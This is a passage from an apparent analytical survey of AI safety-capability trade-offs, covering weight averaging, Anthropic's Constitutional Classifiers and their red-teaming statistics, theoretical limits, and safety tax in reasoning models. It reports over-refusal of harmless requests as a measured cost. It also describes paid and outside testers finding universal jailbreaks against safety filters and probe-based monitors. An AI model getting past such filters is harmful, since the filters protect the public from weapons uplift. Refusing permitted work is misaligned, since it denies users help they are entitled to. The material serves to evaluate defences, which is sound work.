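Lin and colleagues suggest that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, which are less likely to fail together. They expected, and found, that averaging helps most in the early layers, whose basic features serve both kinds of task. So they divided the model into three blocks of layers, gave each block its own α, and searched for the combination with the best preference score at a given average α. This pushed the curve out further than plain averaging did.

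They also applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, an openly available model. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.10% to 9.32%, its reading score from 37.47 to 38.93, its common-sense score from 66.34 to 66.55 and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. The averaged model therefore beat the unaveraged one on all four measures, but only the curves provide evidence that separate values of α beat a single one. A second model gained as little as 0.1 points on one measure, with no margin of error given. The win rate measures how much a judge likes the answers, which is only loosely related to safety.

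This baseline has become strong, as a newer study shows. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) blended models from before and after post-training and measured accuracy and calibration. Post-training had made the models badly overconfident. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.5% before post-training and 29.1% after. A blend with 70% of the weight on the later version scored 33.0%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.320 after post-training and 0.065 in the blend. The blends generally did better than a straight line between the two original models' results would predict, and some beat the post-trained model on both accuracy and calibration.

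On those two axes, the blend is a clear improvement for anyone who was using the post-trained model. But Hu and colleagues found that toxicity rises as the blend moves towards the original model, and they warn that blending could weaken the model's refusals. An evaluator would need to include toxicity as a third axis before calling the blend a shift in safety. Still, any training method meant to reduce the alignment tax should at least have a better curve than blending, which needs no training and can run without specialised chips.

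### Constitutional Classifiers: the first generation

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented case for testing the procedure. They are language models that screen conversations and block content that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To train them, Anthropic writes a "constitution" listing what is permitted and forbidden, then has a model generate examples of both. The classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, and especially universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field.

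In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a prototype that prioritized robustness. According to Anthropic's accompanying post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours attacking the prototype for rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

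The team then built a more practical version. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

It is hard to say whether the second version shifted the frontier or only moved back along it from the prototype's extreme position. People attacked the prototype, while the published evidence for the practical version came from automated tests, so the paper has no common safety score for the two. When Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025, one entrant found a universal jailbreak. This demonstration doesn't match the earlier trial either, because participants got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was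 detailed enough. A real attacker would not have that feedback.

### Four systems in one table

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four systems:

- The last-generation system has one filter for the user's prompt and a smaller one that reads the model's answer by itself. It is Cunningham and colleagues' own reimplementation of the 2025 design.
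- The exchange classifier is a single filter that reads the answer together with the prompt.
- The two-stage cascade has a cheap exchange classifier that reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one.
- The production system replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the two scores together decide whether to block.

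A probe needs little extra compute because it reuses computation the model has already done. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

To measure safety, they paid people to attack each system and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities". These are attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Lower is better in every column of the table except the raw counts.

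| System | Relative computing cost | Vulnerabilities found | Per thousand test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Going from the last generation to the exchange classifier halves both the vulnerability rate and the refusals but takes 50% more computing power, so neither system is better on every measure. This looks like a move along the frontier, trading computing power for safety, but that can't be confirmed from the table because nobody reports how safe the older design would have been with the same computing power.

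The two-stage cascade is better than the exchange classifier in every column and uses less than a fifth of the compute. On these figures it dominates both earlier systems, as we would expect if the frontier had shifted outward.

The production system uses an eighth as much compute as the cascade and has the lowest vulnerability rate, but it refuses 5.0 requests in every 10,000, against the cascade's 3.6. It therefore dominates the last generation but not the cascade or the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as having the best trade-off. That judgement depends on preferences, and is reasonable for a developer who values an eightfold saving in compute above one or two extra refusals in 10,000. They could have tested dominance directly by adjusting the production system's threshold until it refused 3.6 in every 10,000 requests on the same traffic, then measuring its vulnerability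 rate.

Even the difference in refusals is uncertain. The figure for the production system comes from a month of "shadow deployment", in which the filter recorded its decisions on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other figures come from the first week after each system's release. Different users asking different questions could explain a gap of this size.

### Could chance explain the drop in vulnerabilities?

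The rates look precise, but they rest on very few events. A simple test shows how much they can bear. The last-generation system and the exchange classifier received 921,000 queries between them, of which 24.5% went to the exchange classifier. If the two were equally robust, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up there, and one would expect between three and four. The probability of two or fewer is

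P = Σₖ₌₀² C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25.

Two equally good systems would therefore produce a gap at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four.

The same calculation gives 0.11 for the cascade and 0.15 for the production system, each compared with the last generation. It gives 0.51 for the production system against the cascade, so the claim that the final version is more robust than the one before has almost no statistical support. The claim that the cascade "matches" the exchange classifier has equally weak support. With five vulnerabilities against two, a 95% interval for the cascade's rate runs from about a sixth of the exchange classifier's rate to ten times it.

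These figures probably understate the uncertainty. They are calculated as if vulnerabilities were independent, but a tester who finds one successful approach may submit several versions of it.

Pooling the three newer systems, which all read answers together with their prompts, gives slightly stronger evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. A gap that large would occur by chance about 4% or 5% of the time. This is the paper's best statistical evidence that the exchange design is more robust, though an evaluator who pools the systems only after seeing the results should discount it somewhat.

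A team would need about 2.4 million queries per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the vulnerability rate at the usual 5% significance level. That is about three and a half times as many as the last-generation system received and more than ten times as many as the exchange classifier received.

The paper's other measures of robustness don't all agree. Testers found four attacks on the last-generation system that got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, and they estimated that these took an average of 27 hours' work. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. No tester in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. That is a reason for caution about the production system's record of no universal jailbreak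 in about 1,700 hours. Paid testers had also failed to find one in the 2025 prototype.

### Separating the method from everything else that changed

Even a real difference between two rows of the table might not come from the methods named in those rows, because the systems guarded different models. The last-generation system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. A newer model may refuse more attacks by itself. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much for their first comparison, because Sharma and colleagues had found that the whole system's robustness depends mostly on the filter.

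The filters also differ in size. The last-generation system used a small model to check answers, while the exchange classifier uses a larger one, Claude Haiku 3.5, and so needs more compute. Its lower vulnerability rate could come from checking the prompt and answer together, as intended, or from using a more capable model. Testing the older design with a larger answer filter, at a total compute of 150, would separate the two explanations.

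For the last two systems, Anthropic also changed the rules for its testers. It raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers practice questions with the marking scheme, and stopped counting their queries against a credit limit. It paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones. Better-prepared and better-paid testers should find more, which would make the newer systems look worse than they are. But uncounted queries may encourage testers to submit more attempts per discovery, which would lower the rate per thousand. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

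A subtler problem is that the filter affects the total number of queries used as its denominator. To leave out people using the free access for other things, the total includes only testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, and who meets that threshold depends partly on how readily the filter refuses.

Cost is easier to trace. It fell by a factor of about 43 from the exchange classifier to the production system. Cunningham and colleagues state that the updated second-stage classifier, built from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, was alone three times cheaper than the exchange classifier, which they attribute to improvements to the pipeline. The cascade cut cost by a factor of 5.4 in total, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade design. The stated sizes of the two stages suggest slightly more. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second and passes on 10% of traffic,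 the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as the second stage alone, a reduction by a factor of 2.3. The probe accounts for the remaining factor of about eight in the overall reduction.

The cascade and the probe account for roughly a factor of 14 in the 43-fold improvement, and the other factor of three comes from better models and engineering that Anthropic would have wanted anyway. The full factor of 43 shows how much more efficiently Anthropic can now filter, but only the factor of 14 can be credited to research on filters.

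The reduction in compute is large enough to outweigh the doubts about robustness. If Anthropic had only the last-generation design and 3.5 units of compute on the table's scale, it could filter a random 3.5% of its traffic and leave the rest unprotected. It might have done better with a much smaller filter, but nobody tested one. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval, where the production system is 1.8 times as vulnerable as the last generation, it would still be far safer than that mixture. The table is therefore good evidence of an outward shift, in that the same protection now takes less compute, but much weaker evidence that protection has improved.

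### The paper's one full curve

Cunningham and colleagues also ran an experiment much closer to the six-step procedure. They took about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by testers whose work was not used to train the filters. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Then they varied the probe's threshold for calling in the external classifier, and plotted the attack success rate against the amount of computation used.

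The combination of probe and classifier did better than the cascade, and at some settings it beat the external classifier used alone with a hundredth of the compute. The probe and the classifier make fairly different mistakes, so each catches some of what the other misses. Because the attacks, the guarded model and the refusal rate were the same throughout, this curve is better evidence for the probe than any row of the table.

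The comparison has three weaknesses. The attacks were fixed, whereas a live attacker would adapt to the probe. The team chose the weights for combining two classifiers using the same data as for the final scores, though equal weights did almost as well. And the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did. Ordinary conversations contain few such questions, so setting the refusal rate on WildChat hides this problem, which mainly affects scientists.

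The hundredfold saving also shrank to about fourteenfold in production, partly because the production system escalates more traffic. That system uses 3.5 units of compute on the table's scale, while running the updated external classifier on all traffic would use about 50.

### Figures that don't share a baseline

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline for that drop is the 0.38 percentage points published in 2025. The drop is 32% from the reimplemented last-generation system, which refused 0.073%. The 2025 figure was also a small-sample estimate of the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, whereas the 2026 figures are the share of traffic that each filter refused.

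The costs are just as easy to confuse. The production system's 3.5 is a percentage of the last-generation filters' cost. Anthropic puts the system's cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running the model it guards, Claude Opus 4. The 23.7% from 2025 is a share of the cost of running a different guarded model, and doesn't belong in the table.

More recent filters show why a developer needs to publish both kinds of error. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Widening the margin moves the filter along the curve. After researchers reported a way around the filter, Anthropic trained a new one that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often.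 This also looks like movement along the curve, although retraining could have shifted part of the curve too.

Reporting results at a stated false-positive rate makes them easier to compare. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Fable 5 assess each conversation for misuse just after answering. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Anyone with a rival method can run it on the same conversations at the same rate and compare. The result is still only one point on a curve, and it measures agreement with another classifier, which may itself miss some misuse.

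In August 2026, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter. When the filter triggers, a less capable model answers instead. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new filter triggers about 85% less often. Anthropic checked that it "would still generally trigger" on dangerous content, but doesn't report how often it misses such content.

Suppose the old filter caught 99% of dangerous requests and flagged 20% of harmless biology questions, and the new one flags only 3% of the harmless questions. If the new filter also catches 99% of dangerous requests, the frontier has shifted. If it catches 95%, the answer depends on how many the old filter would have caught with its threshold loosened until it also flagged 3% of harmless questions. If the old filter would have caught only 90%, the new one shifted the frontier by five points at that setting and also moved along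 it. If the old filter would have caught 97%, Anthropic would have done better to loosen the threshold and skip the retraining. Running both filters on the same dangerous and harmless requests, at several thresholds each, would show which of these happened.

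## Whether part of the trade-off is unavoidable

Comparing trade-off curves shows how a new method performs against known ones, but not how much further undiscovered methods could push the frontier. Estimating that requires knowing the theoretical limit, which is the best combination of safety and capability any method could reach. Several researchers have tried to derive such a limit.

The case for an unavoidable trade-off is strongest when harmless and harmful uses look the same. Suppose 1,000 people send a model an identical question about a toxic compound, and ten of them plan to hurt someone. A model that receives only the text cannot tell them apart. If it refuses, it denies help to the other 990 as well as the ten. If it answers at random half the time, it helps about 495 harmless users and five dangerous ones. No training method can do better with the same information. Young argues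 that persuading and manipulating people take the same skills, such as anticipating objections, and that knowledge of advanced chemistry overlaps with knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds.

Even this limit depends on what the developer holds fixed. For example, a developer that can verify which users work in a laboratory can answer them and refuse the rest.

### Young's frontier, step by step

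A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called representations. One can picture each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, and that moving it in another makes the model better at some task. The angle between the two directions is α. His formula then follows in four steps:

1. Safety training moves the representation by an arrow of length B at most. This limit reflects the penalty that developers usually impose on a model for drifting away from the original.
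2. The part of the arrow along the capability direction is the change in capability, ΔC.
3. By Pythagoras's theorem, the part at right angles to that direction can be at most √(B² − ΔC²) long.
4. Each unit along the capability direction changes safety by cos α, and each unit at right angles to it raises safety by at most sin α.

The greatest possible gain in safety, ΔS, is therefore

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

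For example, if B = 1 and α = 120°, safety and capability partly conflict, with cos α = −0.5 and sin α ≈ 0.87. If capability stays the same, the developer can gain 0.87 in safety. If it accepts a capability loss of 0.5, it can gain 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.0 in safety, the most the budget allows. The developer can therefore get most of the available safety without losing capability, but the last 0.13 requires that loss of 0.5. It could also raise safety and capability by 0.5 each, because the original model was inside the curve.

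The table gives the greatest safety gain for three budgets and angles.

| Lowest acceptable change in capability | B = 1, α = 120° | B = 1.2, α = 120° | B = 1, α = 100° |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| +0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

A developer that picks a different row in the same column moves along the frontier. If researchers find a way to build models in which safety and capability conflict less, α falls, say from 120° to 100°. This is a move to a different column, and it shifts the frontier outward.

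A larger B is harder to classify. It also raises the whole curve, but a developer can get it without new knowledge by relaxing the penalty on drift. The model then moves further from the original, and abilities not on the plot may get worse. An increase in B is an outward shift only if a discovery lets the model move further without such losses.

### A tax that should shrink as models grow

Young converts the angle into a tax rate, τ. For a single capability, τ = cos²α, which is 0.25 at 120°. For several, it is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space spanned by the capability directions. He then splits the rate in two:

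τ = τ₀ + R(d).

The irreducible tax, τ₀, comes from real connections between safety and particular abilities, such as persuasion. The remainder, R(d), arises because a model typically represents more features than it has dimensions, d, so even unrelated features overlap slightly. This overlap shrinks in larger models because they have more dimensions.

If m′ unrelated abilities point in random directions, R(d) is about m′/d. With 400 abilities, R(d) is 0.1 in a model with 4,000 dimensions and 0.025 in one with 16,000. If τ₀ is 0.13, the whole tax falls from 0.23 to about 0.16, and it never falls below 0.13. If larger models also acquire more abilities, the tax may not fall at all, because R(d) stays the same when m′ grows in proportion to d.

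Young therefore proposes a practical test, plotting the tax on each task against model size. If the tax keeps falling, larger models will solve the problem. If it levels off, the trade-off is fundamental and the developer must change what it trains the model to do.

This test may be hard to carry out. Under Young's assumptions, a single unrelated task has an average tax of 1/d, or 0.00025 in a model with 4,000 dimensions. Crowding matters only when it adds up over many tasks, so the decline on any one task would probably be too small to measure. A plateau wouldn't be conclusive either, since a training method that is equally clumsy at every model size would also produce one.

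Evidence on whether the trade-off depends on model size is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which training on human preferences made models below about 10 billion parameters less capable but improved models with 13 and 52 billion. In other experiments it lists, the loss on a word-prediction test didn't depend on size.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, asked models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa. They defined the safety tax as how much more often a model refuses sensitive questions than harmless ones. Across 17 models of known size, they found no significant correlation between size and the tax (r = 0.17, p = 0.52). The models came from several families, so differences in training could hide an effect of size.

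The training method mattered. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% to 36% over three stages of training, but the answers it still gave did not become less accurate. GPT-5 had almost no safety tax and gave the most accurate answers to sensitive questions. Most of the tax that Zahraei and colleagues measured is therefore avoidable, and developers whose models refuse more could reduce it by catching up with GPT-5. However, their measure counts refusals, so it provides little evidence about whether safety training damages a model's other abilities.

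### Why a squared tax rate can mislead

Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so Young's tax rate is the same whether safety and capability conflict or support each other. The table shows how capability changes when a developer with B = 1 makes the model as safe as possible.

| Angle α | Tax rate τ | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 |
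| 180° | 1 | −1 |

In Young's formula, the unavoidable one-for-one trade-off is at 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC. But he describes the trade-off at 0° as "linear and unavoidable", and writes that safety gains there reduce capability nearly one for one. At 0° his formula becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together.

The error is in the interpretation, since the formula keeps the sign. Young derives a "negative tax", in which improving a capability also improves safety. His squared rate measures only how much safety a developer gives up by holding capability exactly constant. At 60°, for example, holding capability constant limits the safety gain to 0.87, while letting capability rise would allow a gain of 1.0.

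Because of this mistake, a plot of τ that levels off in his diagnostic could reflect either a permanent loss or a permanent gain. Canale recommends recording the effect as a number that can be positive or negative. An evaluator can do this by plotting the actual change in each task's score.

### Whether safety is a direction at all

The theory also assumes that safety and capability are straight directions in the representation. This assumption works well for refusal, since Zahraei and colleagues could move a model's refusal rate from 0% to 100% by adjusting a single direction. It is much less certain that the assumption holds for safety as a whole.

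Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for separate safety directions in five Llama and Qwen models. In one experiment, they trained models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, then removed the parts of the resulting change that lay along the main directions of earlier safety training. This made the models less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and did less damage to mathematical ability.

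Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. This could be evidence of a large built-in alignment tax, but it could equally mean that safety has no single direction whose angle one could measure. In either case, the experiments show only that methods which remove or preserve such directions have limits.

Young acknowledges that his results hold only for small changes and average behaviour, and don't cover attackers who search for a model's weakest point. Averaging also hides that a model can avoid the trade-off by responding differently to different requests, for example by refusing a dangerous one while handling a mathematics problem exactly as before. A filter doesn't change the model's representations at all. Its trade-off comes from harmful and harmless requests that it can't tell apart, and the number of these doesn't depend on any angle inside the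 model it guards.

Young ran no new experiments, but he lists five earlier findings that fit the geometry, including the success of averaging a model's weights and of training methods that avoid directions important for capability. He doesn't claim them as evidence, because they would fit any theory that allows every degree of conflict between safety and capability. His formula is a useful way to describe a trade-off, but nobody has yet shown that it can predict one.

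### Current training methods and a limit one can compute

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit without assuming straight directions. In its setup, a reward model scores every answer, for instance by how safe it is. A developer wants high scores but also wants the new model to stay close to the original. The usual measure of the distance between the two models is the KL divergence, which grows the more the answers' probabilities change.

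If r is an answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty on drift, the best possible model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the average reward then rises by

λ × [KL(original, aligned) + KL(aligned, original)].

Suppose half of a model's answers are safe and earn a reward of 1, and the other half are unsafe and earn 0. With λ = 1, the best model gives safe answers e/(1 + e), or 73%, of the time. The average reward rises by 0.23, which equals the sum of the two divergences, 0.12 and 0.11. A developer can estimate this limit before training, usually from about 1,000 of the original model's answers to each question.

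Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared three methods with the limit. Two of them, PPO and GRPO, are widely used forms of reinforcement learning that adjust the model. The third, best-of-N sampling, leaves the model unchanged, generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on a safety task and a 1-billion-parameter model on a summarisation task. In both tests, best-of-N came close to the limit at every distance from the original model, while PPO and GRPO fell well short, even after an extensive search for good settings.

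Measured only by reward and drift, developers that use PPO or GRPO are inside the frontier and could reach it by switching to best-of-N. But best-of-N requires much more computation for each answer. With N = 100, the model writes 100 answers for every one that a user sees. A training method that matched best-of-N's reward and drift while generating only one answer would shift the frontier outward, because nobody can yet get that result with so little computation per answer.

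The limit also measures capability less directly than its name suggests. KL divergence is only a stand-in for lost ability, since a model can change its answers a great deal without getting worse, or lose an important skill through a small change. The reward may also be wrong. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that errors in the reward model do more damage as the penalty on drift gets weaker, so a model could reach the computed limit and still be unsafe. A better original model would also have a different limit.

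### Conflicts between sets of training data

Companies often fine-tune an aligned model, meaning they train it further on their own data, and this can weaken its safety even when the data contain nothing harmful. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways to limit this loss of safety.

One is to mix safety examples into the new training, with a weight λ that sets their importance (unrelated to the λ above). Chen and colleagues prove that the loss of capability is at most

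λ × Σ D(x) × KL(x),

where the sum covers every input x that appears in both the safety data and the task data. D(x) is how common the input is in the safety data, and KL(x) is how much the desired answers differ. The formula captures the problem of the identical chemistry questions, because there is a conflict only when the same input calls for different answers. If the two datasets have no inputs in common, the bound is zero and safety costs no capability.

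The other approach keeps the model's parameters close to those of the aligned model. The possible loss of safety then depends on how far the parameters can move and how sensitive safety is to small changes in them. In the experiments, this approach preserved safety well but allowed less improvement on the new task.

Despite the title, these theorems don't prove that a trade-off must occur. They give upper bounds on the losses, but proving that some loss is unavoidable would require a lower bound. They also assume that the model can learn any of the desired answers perfectly. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, and measured "safety" by how well the model still predicted those answers. They found the smallest capability loss when fine-tuning on code, which overlaps little with Orca, but this is evidence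 about forgetting general instructions more than about refusing harmful requests.

Tests of actual harmfulness suggest that the trade-off varies from model to model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) examines SafeLoRA, a popular method for protecting safety during fine-tuning. SafeLoRA made Llama models safer but consistently less capable. Qwen models followed a different pattern. After fine-tuning on a set of science questions, one Qwen model was both less safe and less accurate with SafeLoRA than without it.

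### An earlier dispute over robust image classifiers

Researchers in computer vision had a similar argument a few years earlier. Small changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Training on such adversarial images makes a classifier more robust but usually less accurate on ordinary images.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this trade-off can be unavoidable. In their example, a classifier has one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak clues, which together are right more than 99% of the time. An attacker can make tiny changes that reverse the weak clues but not the strong one. A classifier that uses only the strong clue scores 95% with or without an attack. However much training data it has, a classifier that scores 99% without an attack scores at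 most 19% under attack, and one that scores 96% without an attack scores at most 76% under attack.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) accepted the trade-off and designed a training method, TRADES, around it. Their entry won a competition with about 2,000 submissions.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images don't resemble the example. In four standard datasets, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images, the distance between images of different classes was at least three times the size of the changes attackers usually make. Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are this far apart, a classifier can be both fully accurate and fully robust. They concluded that the observed trade-off comes from the training methods, not the task.

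Their own tests show the frontier moving. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a network given ordinary adversarial training correctly classified 83.5% of normal images and 43.5% of attacked ones. TRADES at one setting did better on both, with 85.6% and 46.6%, although its designers had started from the idea of a trade-off. On photographs of house numbers, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and the accuracy of TRADES rose from 91.9% to 94.1% on normal images and from 54.4% to 62.4% on attacked ones. Since dropout was already well known, much of that improvement was arguably catch-up.

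But proving that a good classifier exists doesn't show how to find it. Normal training still reached about 94% on CIFAR-10's ordinary images, well above any of the robust methods. Prach and Lampert (2024) offer an explanation in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They construct problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but the data needed to learn a robust one grows exponentially with the number of features. With less data, robust accuracy stays near chance. They also found that more data reliably made classifiers more robust on real images. A trade-off can therefore be unavoidable with today's data without being built into the task, so an evaluator who hears that a trade-off is "fundamental" should ask what the proof holds fixed, such as the amount of training data.

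### A tax that differs at each level of capability

A limit that holds for today's models may not hold for later ones. In Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions, the required investment in safety, as a share of investment in capability, can rise and fall as systems improve.

Suppose a $1 billion system needs $50 million of safety work, a $10 billion system needs $3 billion, and a $100 billion system needs $5 billion. The required tax is 5%, then 30%, then 5%. A company that always spends 10% on safety is safe when it builds the $1 billion and $100 billion systems but not the $10 billion one. If a new technique halves the tax for the $1 billion system only, evaluators will correctly report an outward shift, but the company will still be unsafe when it builds the $10 billion system.

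Canale measured how one part of the tax, the computation needed to bring a fault below a fixed rate, changes with model size. For image-style attacks adapted to small text classifiers, this computation grew as the 0.60 power of model size, so doubling the size raised it by about half. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the computation needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size, while for stated preferences such as seeking power it grew as the 0.48 power. Correcting these faults therefore took less computation relative to model size as the models grew.

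These trends may not hold for much larger models, for two reasons. The growth became steeper among the larger Qwen models, and the work needed to correct some faults may start small but grow faster than the rest. Suppose correcting one fault takes 100 × N^0.5 units of work and correcting another takes N^1.5, where N is the model's size. At N = 1, the second fault accounts for about 1% of the work, so measurements on small models would mostly reflect the first. The second fault's share rises to half at N = 100 and 99% at N = 10,000.

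The required tax also depends on how much risk people will accept. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk, and the curves can lie far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is, which may be true of AI. A developer may then be unable to tell whether a 10% tax is more than enough or far too low, even after an evaluator has correctly measured the latest shift. The developer can at least repeat the curve comparison on each new generation of models before relying on a technique that worked on the last one.

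## What tests of safety training have found

Some of InstructGPT's benchmark losses were large. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, training on human preferences lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's score from 69.75 to 51.95, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). When OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's pretraining text into this training, the score rose to 69.93, though training took about twice as long.

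OpenAI also tried a stronger penalty on drift from the original model, and tested both remedies at many strengths on a 1.3-billion-parameter version. Mixing in enough pretraining text restored the lost scores, but even a penalty 100 times the default did not. Testing many strengths comes close to comparing whole curves, and the result is good evidence that mixing was the better method. But the SQuADv2 figure, which comes from prompts with worked examples, overstates the recovery. Without such examples, the large model's score on DROP, which asks for simple calculations from a passage, fell from 27.53 to 13.08, and mixing raised it only to 15.23.

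### The safety tax on reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The researchers trained one such model, s1.1-32B, to imitate refusals of 1,000 harmful questions, using two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning before each refusal is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, it is a long chain of reasoning. They then asked the model 1,000 new harmful questions and counted harmful answers. All figures in the table are percentages.

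| Version of the model | AIME24 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | MATH500 (mathematics) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

After safety training with DirectRefusal, the model almost never gives harmful answers, but it reasons worse than it did before its reasoning training. Safety training with SafeChain halves the number of harmful answers and lowers the model's reasoning score by seven points.

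Two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model mostly followed this pattern. The exception was LIMO-32B, where SafeChain lowered the GPQA score from 49.5 to 41.4 while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. LIMO lost ability without becoming safer, so it did not move along the frontier.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because they tested each dataset at only one setting and used no reinforcement learning. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so SafeChain's drop from 40% to 30% is a difference of three answers. A developer could also have left the reasoning model unchanged and screened its traffic with a filter, as Anthropic had demonstrated a month earlier. That would have preserved nearly all of the model's score of 63.4.

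The count of harmful answers can also mislead. One harmful question in the paper asks for "the f word" in Spanish. The reasoning model found the word, while the SafeChain version tried to answer and got it wrong. If the judge counts the wrong answer as harmless, the model looks safer only because it has become less capable.

Reasoning and safety don't have to conflict. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study of 32 models, found that the three safest were all reasoning models. It also found that distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, may weaken safety. One of the three models in the *Safety Tax* experiments is a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, so distillation may have caused some of its loss of safety.

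### Rewriting the safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the loss comes from making a model imitate text unlike its own. Their method, DGR, has the model restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words, and replaces versions that ramble or comment on the task with the original text. Training then proceeds as before.

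On the smaller s1.1-7B, plain training on DirectRefusal cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, but with DGR it fell only to 48.7%. The average safety score was 96.3% with DGR and 99.5% without it. On another dataset, R1-ACT, DGR raised reasoning accuracy from 21.1% to 42.3% with the same safety score, a clear case of dominance. On the 32-billion-parameter model, DGR raised reasoning accuracy from 47.0% to 60.1%, but the share of unsafe answers also rose, from 3.0% to 6.1%.

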